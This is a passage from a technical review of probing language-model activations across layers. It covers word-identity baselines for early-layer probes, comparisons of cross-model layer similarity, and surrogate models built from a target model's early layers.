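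The second correlation offers another explanation for the first. A task that gains equally from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although it starts gaining at layer 1. Semantic tasks may therefore look deep only because their gains are more spread out. For all eight tasks, the layer that added most was among the first four. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present together throughout the network. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only give the order of the layers, and the step from layer 1 to 2 need not equal the step from layer 20 to 21.

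A reanalysis of Jawahar and colleagues' study of BERT supports the claim that accuracy peaks in earlier layers for surface tasks than for syntactic and semantic ones, but it gives only weak support for syntax coming before semantics. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, peaked at layers 3 and 4 of 12. Three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, and five semantic tasks between layers 6 and 12. The rank correlation between the peak layer and the supposed order (surface, syntactic, semantic) was 0.596 across all ten tasks, but fell to 0.269 without the surface tasks. Differences between layers can also be tiny, as with identifying a sentence's tense, where accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

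Tenney and colleagues had already reported that semantic information was spread across the network, and they described their work as exploratory. The disagreement is thus largely about whether information spread over many layers counts as "deep". For a method that reads early layers, the safer conclusion is that surface properties become readable first. There is much less evidence that early layers contain syntax but not meaning.

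Smaller versions of BERT retain many of these properties. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained models with 4, 8 and 12 layers and probed them for nine of the ten properties in Jawahar and colleagues' study. Probes on each model's best layer identified whether a sentence's object was singular or plural with almost the same accuracy (83.5%, 83.7% and 83.8%). Accuracy at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped rose more with size, from 78.3% to 80.8% to 86.5%.

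These scores may not reflect knowledge of grammar. Alajrami and Aletras also trained a four-layer model to predict random labels for hidden words, which should teach it little about language. A probe on its best layer still reached 81.6% accuracy on the object task. The probe was a small neural network, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found could memorise random word categories, so some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself.

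### Peak depth and centre of mass

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, summarise a probe's accuracy curve with two numbers. Peak depth is the layer with the highest accuracy. The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by accuracy. With layers numbered from 0 to L − 1 and a_ℓ as the accuracy at layer ℓ,

centre of mass = Σ ℓ · a_ℓ / Σ a_ℓ

Dividing the peak layer and the centre of mass by L − 1, where L is the number of layers, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an invented network has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Accuracy is highest at layer 2, so the peak depth is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The weighted sum is 0 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.70 = 4.70, and the accuracies add up to 3.00. The centre of mass is therefore 4.70 / 3.00 ≈ 1.57, which is 0.52 after dividing by 3.

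The centre of mass changes little with the shape of the accuracy curve. If every layer has an accuracy of 0.50, the guessing rate on a balanced yes/no task, the centre of mass is also 0.50. If the first three of four layers score 0.50 and the last scores 1.00, it rises only to 0.60, although the concept was readable only at the last layer. Subtracting the guessing rate from each accuracy first would move it to 1. Niu and colleagues' objection to averaging layer numbers also applies here. Peak depth avoids that problem, but if several layers have similar scores, a small amount of noise can move the peak a long way.

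Diera and Scherp used these measures to study relations between words in Pythia 70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They collected 1,000 pairs for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (where the second word is more general, as in "dog" and "animal") and hyponyms (more specific, as in "dog" and "beagle"). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs, put each pair into three neutral sentences and trained probes to classify the pairs into these five categories.

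Accuracy clearly increased with model size. At its best layer, Pythia 70M scored 0.68 on antonyms and 0.49 on synonyms, compared with 0.98 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. There is no good evidence that size changed the depth at which these relations were readable. The centre of mass was near 0.5 for every relation in every model, but any fairly flat curve would give that value. The peak moved between relations and models in no consistent order, and its confidence intervals were wide.

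The flat curves suggest that even the first layer of the smallest model, Pythia 70M, separates antonyms from the other four categories to a useful degree. Accuracy on antonyms averaged 0.65 over the model's six layers and peaked at 0.68. The layers' shortfalls from the peak therefore add up to about 0.18. Even if the first layer accounted for all of that, its accuracy would still be about 0.50 with five categories to choose from.

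When Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words and changed the label to match, probe accuracy fell by 0.24 to 0.29 on hyponyms, even in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.07 to 0.09 on hypernyms. A probe that had fully captured the direction of the relation should have done about equally well in both orders.

Diera and Scherp kept the words in the training and test pairs separate, which is important for this kind of task. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Ravichander and colleagues probed BERT for hypernyms. Accuracy was above 0.90 when the more specific word had appeared in training, but below 0.60, close to guessing, when both words were new. In Cao and colleagues' own experiments, the form of the words tended to matter more in a model that reads from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do, while context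 tended to matter more in a masked model like BERT. This is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on BERT's layers to current language models.

### Changes between layers without a probe

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) found a similar difference between architectures without using probes or labels. They ran the inputs of 30 tasks through 31 models and pooled the activations into one vector per input at each layer. For each sampled input, they listed its nearest neighbours at one layer and at the next, and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten neighbours and six are the same, the score is 6/14, or about 0.43.

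In six general-purpose left-to-right language models, the average score was 0.121 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. The difference was 0.144 in twelve left-to-right models adapted to produce text embeddings, which are vectors for comparing texts, but only 0.015 in thirteen BERT-type embedding models. The early layers of left-to-right models are therefore still changing which inputs are close to each other, while in BERT-type models the rate of change stays nearly constant.

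This is a bigger problem for some probes than for others. A nearest-neighbour probe like the one Baldock and colleagues used on images depends on which inputs are close together, so its predictions could change considerably from one early layer to the next. A linear probe needs only a direction that separates the two classes, and such a direction can exist while the neighbours are still changing. This may be why sentiment is already readable a quarter of the way through Gemma 2B.

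## Word identity in shallow layers

A probe that recognises positive film reviews from activations a quarter of the way through Gemma 2B may be using an early interpretation of the review, or little more than which words it contains, which is information already in the input. One way to separate these explanations is to train the same probe on the input embeddings, the tokens' vectors before the first layer, because the layers can't contribute to its accuracy there.

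### A probe before the first layer

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran this test for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They had GPT-4o write short texts modelled on sentences from old books, in pairs where one text implied the concept and the other didn't. In one pair for ambition, a man aims to reach a million followers and a woman needs her followers to see something. The researchers removed pairs that named the concept or a close synonym, so words such as "ambitious" and "aspire" could not reveal which text implied the concept. This left 8,296 to 15,350 texts per concept.

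In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the last token's input embedding scored close to chance (50%) on all four concepts, as expected, since the last token is often a full stop. But a probe on the average of all the tokens' input embeddings identified ambition with 87% accuracy, before any attention or feed-forward block had run.

Averaging turns the probe into a bag-of-words classifier. Suppose a text has N tokens, token v occurs c_v times, and e_v is its row in the embedding table. The probe's score is then

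w · (1/N) Σ c_v e_v + b = (1/N) Σ c_v (w · e_v) + b

Once the probe is trained, w · e_v is a fixed score for each token v in the vocabulary, and the formula does not depend on the order of the tokens. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a position vector to each token's starting vector, but the average of these position vectors depends only on the length of the text.

An ordinary bag-of-words classifier learns a separate weight for each word, whereas this one derives all its weights from a single w. Words with similar embeddings therefore receive similar scores, even if some never occurred in training. This may help explain why the probe did so well without the most obvious words.

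Abdelwahab and colleagues report similar patterns in their six other models, which have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For three models, they give exact accuracies (in %) for probes that read the last token after layers 1 and 15:

| Concept | Llama 3 8B, layer 1 | Layer 15 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 | Layer 15 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, layer 1 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81 | 91 | 84 | 91 | 69 | 89 |
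| Investigation | 83 | 90 | 85 | 88 | 74 | 89 |
| Democracy | 79 | 96 | 89 | 94 | 68 | 95 |
| Envy | 84 | 95 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 90 |

In Llama 3 8B, a single layer raises the accuracy of a probe for ambition on the last token from near 50% to 81%. Attention probably explains much of this, since the mixture it adds to the last token at layer 1 is close to a bag of words. The plain average of the input embeddings still does better, at 87%, and 14 more layers raise the last token's accuracy to only 91%. The words alone therefore provide most of what the probe needs to recognise ambition in these texts.

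At layer 1, probes are more accurate on Gemma 2 2B than on the larger Llama 3 8B for three of the four concepts, and much less accurate on Qwen 2.5 0.5B than on either. Some of Qwen's deficit may come from the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained smaller probes on 80 combinations of the activation's entries, chosen to preserve as much variation as possible. For democracy at layer 1, the smaller probes raised accuracy from 68% to 79% in Qwen and from 79% to 88% in Llama. The full probes presumably overfit, so the table understates how much information about the concepts the first layer contains.

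### What the random controls rule out

Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on texts made of random tokens, or on the real texts with random labels, and tested them on the original data. Accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of every model. They conclude that the probes depend on information in the embeddings and on a meaningful link between embeddings and labels, and "are not learning the concepts themselves".

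This control can't show whether that information is about a concept or only about which words appear. A classifier that only counted words would also fall to 50%, because random labels remove any link between "million" and ambition. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, each word kept the same random category throughout, so a probe that recognised words could still succeed. The averaged input embeddings are the more informative comparison here, because they show how well a probe can do from the words alone.

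The 87% may also partly reflect how GPT-4o writes about ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test texts come from the same generator and prompts, and that subtle patterns may still reveal the label. The average could do worse on texts by other writers.

Averaging also works badly on long texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. They followed the probes' output word by word at layer 13 of Llama 3 8B. With last-token activations, the average output for ambition rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. With a running average of all activations so far, this pattern disappeared. The linking sentences are the 11th and 22nd in each story, so they make up only about 1/11 and 1/22 of the running average when they end.

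They take this as evidence that the model does more than collect words. However, the running average failed at layer 13, after the model had put the words in context, so the failure has more to do with averaging over a long text than with the limits of words. An average over only the last twenty words might have tracked the concept much better. The danger for an operator is that a harmful sentence in a long, otherwise innocent prompt may hardly change the average.

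Early layers could sometimes track the concept through a story when the probe read the latest token instead. For each combination of model and concept, Abdelwahab and colleagues selected the layer that tracked the concept best. This layer was in the first third of the network in 6 of the 28 combinations. For democracy in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, it was layer 5 of 24.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) also found a large benefit from combining tokens. Linear probes separated groups of drugs almost perfectly when given the summed activations of the drug group's tokens, but did much worse on single tokens. The paper concludes that the meaning emerges through aggregation. Word identity could produce the same result, since the pieces of a name may together identify the group even when no single piece does.

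### Recovering the token from its activation

If shallow layers mostly represent words, it should be easy to recover each token from its activation there. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with a token-identity probe. For a token's activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ, the probe computes

z = W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ

p(v) = softmax over all tokens v of α_ℓ · cos(z, e_v)

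Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and α_ℓ is a learned scale. The probe gives the highest probability to the token whose input embedding is closest in direction to z. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and z = (0.8, 0.6), the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. The first token then gets a probability of 0.55 with α_ℓ = 1 and 0.88 with α_ℓ = 10. Cosines never exceed 1, so without the scale the probe could not give any token a probability close to 1.

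Training starts with W_ℓ as the identity matrix, which leaves h_ℓ unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages W_ℓ from straying far from the identity. The probe therefore tests whether the activation is still close to the token's own starting vector, up to a modest linear correction. Rizwan and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 50-token passages from Wikipedia. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two text-embedding models, one based on Qwen 3 and the other on Gemma 3.

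Token identity was easiest to decode in the earliest layers, as expected, because an early activation is the starting vector plus only a few layers' additions. Decoding then became less accurate, with the highest loss around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers and worsened again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the final decline to the training objective, which increasingly shapes the last layers.

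Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, agree about the early layers but find a decline afterwards with no late recovery. They trained probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", in 25 models ranging from 110 million to 8 billion parameters. In English, the accuracy of linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 in every group of models and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-type models and least in the large left-to-right ones. The two experiments use different probes and labels, which may explain why their results differ in the late layers.

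Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The probes learned these labels almost as well as the real base forms, so selectivity stayed near zero. This is expected if the activation simply identifies the word, because a probe that can distinguish "walked" from other words can learn any label for it. For grammatical form, such as tense or number, accuracy stayed near 0.9 or above at most depths in English, with a higher selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6.

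A small reader model's early layers preserve the words about as well as a larger model's do. But the target model receives the same words, so a probe that reads only word identity can work even if the two networks have nothing in common except their input.

### The path from words to meaning

Word identity could fade because the layers gradually replace it with meaning. To check this, Rizwan and colleagues also turned each layer's activations into one vector per text and tested these vectors on MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. Its tasks include sorting bank customers' questions by purpose, detecting toxic comments, retrieving relevant documents and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

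| Part of the network | Token identity | MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layers | Easiest to decode | Below their best, but improving |
| Roughly 40–60% of the depth | Hardest to decode | Falling or stagnant |
| Later layers | Partly recovers | Recover, usually peaking in the last few layers |
| Final layers | Falls again | Sometimes below the peak |

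Words therefore become harder to recover in the middle layers of these networks, without a matching improvement in how well those layers represent meaning. This pattern doesn't hold for every task. Reranking scores barely changed with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly. Jin and colleagues also didn't find a general dip in the middle layers. Which layers appear weak may depend on both the task and how tokens are pooled.

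Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. On two Gemma models, accuracy fell in the middle layers and only partly recovered in the later ones. The early layers' accuracy may overstate how well they represent word senses, because it may again depend heavily on word identity. A probe that detects only the word can rule out most of the 1,000 senses and choose the most common of those left.

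Shared words still affect similarity in deep layers. In a test on 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues compared each article's reference summary with a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing activations from a late layer of a BERT-type model, scored the irrelevant text at least as high as the reference summary in 64% of cases. Using a deeper layer therefore does not guarantee that a similarity-based method will be unaffected by wording.

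### Two sentences with the same words

Consider these two sentences:

- I want to hide the knife, not use it.
- I want to use the knife, not hide it.

The two sentences contain the same words and punctuation, but someone screening messages for threats would want to treat them differently. Suppose a probe on the input embeddings gives "knife" a score of 3.0, "hide" 1.5, "use" 0.4, "not" −0.5, and everything else zero. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, both sentences have 11 tokens and a total score of 4.4, so both have a mean of 0.4. With b = 0, the probe gives each sentence a probability of 0.60.

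The two averages are the same vector, so every probe, however complex or well trained, must give both sentences the same output. On a test made entirely of such pairs, with one sentence of each pair labelled as a threat, any probe would have an accuracy of exactly 50%.

The first attention block makes a distinction possible. "Use" follows "I want to" in one sentence and "I want to hide the knife, not" in the other, so attention adds different mixtures to its vector. After ℓ layers, the average activation is

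average of the input embeddings + average of all the additions up to layer ℓ

The first term is the same for both sentences, so only the second can separate them. In a shallow layer, the second term comes from only a few rounds of attention. A probe trained on ordinary texts may also give the second term little weight, because the first was enough to classify most of those texts.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that deeper layers don't necessarily make such differences prominent. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with the reversed "The author saved the lawyer" and with the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the original meaning. On 24 such sets, people rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original. But on the full 94 sets, the reversed sentence's activations were more similar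 to the original's than the passive sentence's were in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. This result held across layers and when they averaged the tokens' activations.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax affects these activations more than who did what to whom. Shared words probably matter too, because the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". In all four models, the passive sentence was also closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same meaning and syntax as the original but different nouns and a different verb.

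Similarity over the whole activation could hide a small component that represents the roles. Denning and colleagues looked for one by training linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had matching or reversed roles, and found little evidence of role information in the hidden units. But the test may have been too strict, because the classifier received the difference between the two activations. If a single number encoded the roles, the difference in that number would be zero for matching sentences and either positive or negative for reversed ones, depending on which sentence came first. No linear rule can separate zero from both positive and negative values. Some of BERT's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, did represent the roles reliably.

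Rizwan and colleagues tested embedding models trained specifically to compare meanings. Each test used an original sentence, a paraphrase and a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. A layer passed if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the third sentence. The models were nearly perfect when the third sentence changed a person or place, but did poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation.

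### When words are enough

Word identity is enough when the property follows from the vocabulary. Topic is one example, since a text about football tends to use different words from one about tax. Some labels also follow from the vocabulary because of how they are defined. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests to AI agents partly by whether they would change something in the outside world, judging this by the verb. "Find a hotel" therefore does not count as a change, even if the user means to book one. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted this label with 99.24% accuracy.

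Choo and colleagues also tested requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In one, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists and asks for that number. The title suggests that the agent must look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. On 220 such requests, the probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three of the study's labels right more often than the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings, by 20 to 24 percentage points.

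Only part of that advantage can come from early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for judging whether a request needs calculation or comparison was at a relative depth of 0.22. The best layer was at 0.44 for judging whether a request needs outside information, and at 0.50 for judging whether it changes anything. Choo and colleagues chose these layers using ordinary requests, where wording is a more reliable guide to these properties.

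Words also predict less accurately when new inputs come from different sources than the training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies from their synthetic conversations about high- and low-stakes situations. On the evaluation datasets, it did significantly worse than their attention-weighted probe. The probe used a deeper layer of a much larger model, so the comparison shows that context helps, but not that a small model's first few layers would provide it.

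An early-layer probe should therefore have to beat a baseline that uses the same text without the layers, such as the averaged input embedding, an n-gram classifier of harmful text or a text embedding that predicts answer length. If it doesn't, the baseline is the better choice because it also takes less compute. Averaging the input embeddings of a 500-token prompt in Llama 3.2 1B takes about a million additions, while running the model's first four layers takes roughly 250 billion operations.

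## Matching layers by depth across 24 language models

A probe is applied to one network at a time, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a small model's early layers organise inputs in the same way as a larger model's. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the layers of different models directly. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages dominated by news articles, through 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and stored the activation of each text's last token after every layer.

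A study of 24 language models found that layers at corresponding depths of different models tend to represent the same texts as similar, whereas layers at different depths of the same model tend to differ in which texts they represent as similar.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Because entry-by-entry comparison doesn't work across models, Wolfram and Schein compare which texts lie close together at each layer. For a text x, let N_f(x) be the k texts with the closest activations at layer f of one model, and N_g(x) the k closest at layer g of the other. For n texts,

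mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity = Σ |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / (k · n)

The sum runs over all the texts, and |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists. Wolfram and Schein set k to 10 and measure closeness by the angle between activations.

As a toy example, suppose five texts each have an activation with a single entry, closeness is measured by the difference between entries, and k = 2.

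| Text | Entry at layer f | Neighbours | Entry at layer g | Neighbours | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, C | 2 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 2 | A, C | 2 |
| C | 2 | A, B | 9 | D, E | 0 |
| D | 5 | C, E | 12 | C, E | 2 |
| E | 6 | C, D | 14 | C, D | 2 |

The layers share 8 of 10 neighbours, so their similarity is 8 / (2 × 5) = 0.8. A and B are twice as far apart at layer g as at layer f, but this doesn't lower the score, because the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours.

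If both lists were random, the expected score would be k / (n − 1). That is 0.5 in the toy example and about 0.005 for 2,048 texts and k = 10. Wolfram and Schein calculate that, with their settings, random lists would almost never score above 0.02.

### From one text to a diagonal

One of the 2,048 texts is about a training series for ice climbing. At layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the text's ten nearest neighbours include a report on charges at a Swedish court and a quiz about a baking programme. Seven of the ten are also among its nearest neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. By layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours have changed, but six of the new ones are also among its nearest neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

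The neighbouring texts at the two earlier layers seem to have little in common, except that many end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein acknowledge that this superficial feature may dominate the activations at those layers. They found no such feature at the later layers, but say one may exist.

An affinity matrix compares two whole models. It contains the similarity of every pair of layers, with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so their matrix has 1,344 entries. The highest values run along a diagonal, from the first layers of both models to the last. The best match for a layer is usually at a similar relative depth, but the correspondence is loose. For example, layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma are at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48.

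A small model's early layers therefore resemble a larger model's early layers, not its deep ones, which limits how useful a reader model can be. Jin and colleagues found that questions needing several steps of reasoning were hard to classify from the first quarter of the layers even in Llama 2 13B, and a smaller model's early layers are unlikely to do better. But the matrices don't show whether early layers can predict any particular property, since a linear probe doesn't depend on which texts are closest.

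### Testing every pair of models

Wolfram and Schein tested whether the average similarity is higher on the diagonal than off it. Most of the matrices aren't square, so they needed a broader definition of the diagonal. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least m, row i and column j are on the diagonal if

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, n − m is 10, so layer 10 of Llama is on the diagonal with layers 10 to 20 of Gemma.

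The average was higher on the diagonal than off it for all 276 pairs of models. A standard t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it assumes that the entries are independent, which they aren't, because adjacent layers have similar activations. Wolfram and Schein therefore also made 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix by resampling blocks of 5 × 5 entries, which preserves the similarity between adjacent entries but breaks up the diagonal. The largest p-value from this second test was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10.

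Some of these pairs are closely related models, such as the original and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so their agreement is unsurprising. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence of a shared progression.

The test provides little information about models of very different depth. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80, so the test counts layers 4 to 68 of the large model as "on the diagonal" for layer 4 of the small one. The diagonal covers 81% of this matrix, so a significant result shows only that the most mismatched layers are less similar than the rest.

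In Wolfram and Schein's matrix comparing Llama 3.1 70B with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one. The large model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the small model, and the late layers were all fairly similar to each other. They describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. They tentatively suggest that every model needs the early layers to parse its input, while a smaller model can compress the more abstract work of the middle layers.

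If this is right, relative depth is a poor way to match the first layers of two models with very different depths. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B is a quarter of the way through the network, but it would match roughly layer 8 of the 70B model (relative depth 0.10) instead of layer 20. The reader's early layers would resemble a shallower part of the target than their relative depth suggests. The one-to-one pattern presumably ends sooner in Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers.

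### Other texts and surface features

The diagonal also appears with film reviews from IMDb. It disappears with random strings of 100 letters, numbers and punctuation marks. On these strings, the early and late layers of different models all resemble each other, but the middle layers don't. Wolfram and Schein found that the early and late layers tend to group strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" has neighbours that also end in "Uc".

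Two early layers can therefore score highly because both reflect the end of the text, even if neither represents its meaning. Using last-token activations makes this more likely, and the Twitter example suggests that it also happens with ordinary web pages. A surface baseline, such as a list of neighbours based only on shared final words, would help here, but Wolfram and Schein don't include one. They point out that a shared superficial feature would still need explaining, since different layers of the same model represent different features. That is a good argument for a shared progression, but it doesn't show that the early layers are more informative than the words.

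In a stricter test, Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages from books and the other model German translations of them. Similarity fell, but a weak diagonal remained, with the middle layers more similar to each other than to early or late ones. The passages share little vocabulary apart from names, numbers and punctuation, so shared words can't easily explain this pattern. The result is evidence that the models share a representation of meaning mainly in their middle layers, which a method that reads only the early layers would miss.

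Instruction tuning affects the later layers most. The original and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B were similar at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following. This is mildly encouraging for reading early layers, since an untuned reader's early layers may still match a tuned target's.

### Other measures of similarity

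Some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar the same pair is in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's score for independent random activations grows with the number of activation dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Wider models can therefore score higher without being more alike. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers can also inflate scores for deeper models, because they have more pairs to choose from.

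Their correction repeatedly shuffles one network's activations across inputs, recalculates the score each time, and sets a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A measured score s then becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For instance, if s is 0.40 and τ is 0.10, the corrected score is 0.33.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models to test a claim that more capable models represent the world more alike. For CKA, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, which Wolfram and Schein used, it stayed near 0.85, so their measure was little affected. Differences in width couldn't have produced the diagonal they found anyway, because all layers of a transformer have activations of the same length.

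Sharing neighbours is a fairly weak form of agreement. Gröger and colleagues found that the models agreed on which inputs were close together but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast on a larger scale. It connected all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of links, and the networks agreed on many of the links but much less on their lengths. Both studies compared language with vision, and two language models may well agree more closely. Even so, a probe trained on one model would need a learned translation before it would work on another's activations.

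The diagonal may also be broader than Wolfram and Schein's examples suggest. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2 on 1,024 image captions, averaging the activations of all tokens. The mutual nearest-neighbour score was around 0.5 for many pairs of early and middle layers. This score isn't directly comparable with scores on 2,048 web texts. Herbst and colleagues note that earlier work found that scores fall when the number of inputs grows and k stays the same.

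*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* supports the diagonal with a method that doesn't use neighbours. For every pair of layers, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* trains a linear map f to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The error is

‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The error was lowest for layers at the same relative depth. The larger model thus seems to spread a similar computation over more layers, although both models come from one family.

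Several layers of one model may correspond to a single layer of another. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matches all the layers of two models at once and lets each layer divide its weight among several others. Early layers again matched early layers, and single layers of the shallower model matched several consecutive layers of the deeper one. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct one model's activations from another's, using 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned matches also followed depth, but each layer was matched to a band of layers in the other model. When the source model was the smaller one, the learned match scored 0.808 on one retrieval measure, compared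 with 0.686 for a fixed match by relative depth. Reading several adjacent early layers may therefore work better than reading only one.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) concludes that matching layer k of one model with layer k of another is not meaningful. It reduces each layer's activations to the two dimensions with the most variation and finds that the middle layers of four transformers look unlike one another. This counts more against matching by layer number than by relative depth, and two such plots can look different even if each text has the same neighbours in both. A more worrying result is that a few unusual kinds of text can inflate agreement between models. Agreement on which categories of text are similar fell from 0.914 to 0.808 when code and multilingual text were excluded, and shuffled labels gave 0.627.

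Similar layers are also not interchangeable. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The maps fitted the training data almost perfectly, but text generated from the mapped activations answered none of the 100 test questions correctly. Only maps between the last layers worked. The test itself may explain part of the failure, because it seems to pass the mapped activations straight to the target model's output step, which normally receives activations from the final layer.

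### A surrogate made from the target's own layers

A small model can avoid the matching problem if it contains the target's own first layers. Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* to train vision encoders, which turn an image into vectors that a language model processes alongside its text tokens. Training an encoder with a 70-billion-parameter model attached is expensive, so they trained it with a smaller surrogate and then attached it to the full model without further training, which they call zero-shot grafting.

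To decide which layers to keep, they applied the target's output step to every layer, as in the logit lens, and measured how far each layer's prediction was from the final one:

D(q_ℓ ‖ p) = Σ q_ℓ · log(q_ℓ / p)

Here q_ℓ is the probability that layer ℓ gives to the actual next token at a position in the text, p is the final layer's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over positions. The result is zero when the two layers give the same probabilities. They plotted it for 300 random samples and looked for the layer where the curves came together and began to fall steadily towards zero. This transition was around layer 16 of 28 in Llama 3B, layer 17 of 32 in Llama 8B and layer 40 of 80 in Llama 70B. The "early phase" here therefore covers about half the network, well beyond the first third.

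The surrogate keeps the layers before the transition point and the final layer. A single trainable layer, the "translator", replaces the layers between them. It starts as a copy of the first layer it replaces, and Yue and colleagues train it on text and image instructions. The surrogate for Llama 70B has 37 billion parameters.

They made three surrogates for Llama 8B to test how many early layers are needed. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of the resulting encoders on SEED-Bench, a test of image and video understanding.

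| First layers kept | Encoder with the surrogate | Encoder grafted to Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 26.9 | 50.7 |
| 17 | 55.4 | 56.1 |

An encoder trained with the full Llama 8B scored 57.5%. Keeping 12 layers, a relative depth of 0.38, therefore preserved most of what was needed to train the encoder, even though the surrogate itself performed badly, but keeping six layers was not enough. However, when a surrogate keeps fewer layers, a single translator also has to replace more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

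The kept layers also have to stay unchanged. In a surrogate for Llama 3B, Yue and colleagues trained the early layers along with the translator. The encoder's score with the surrogate rose from 53.2% to 59.8%, but its score after grafting fell from 53.1% to 40.7% because the retrained layers no longer matched the target's.

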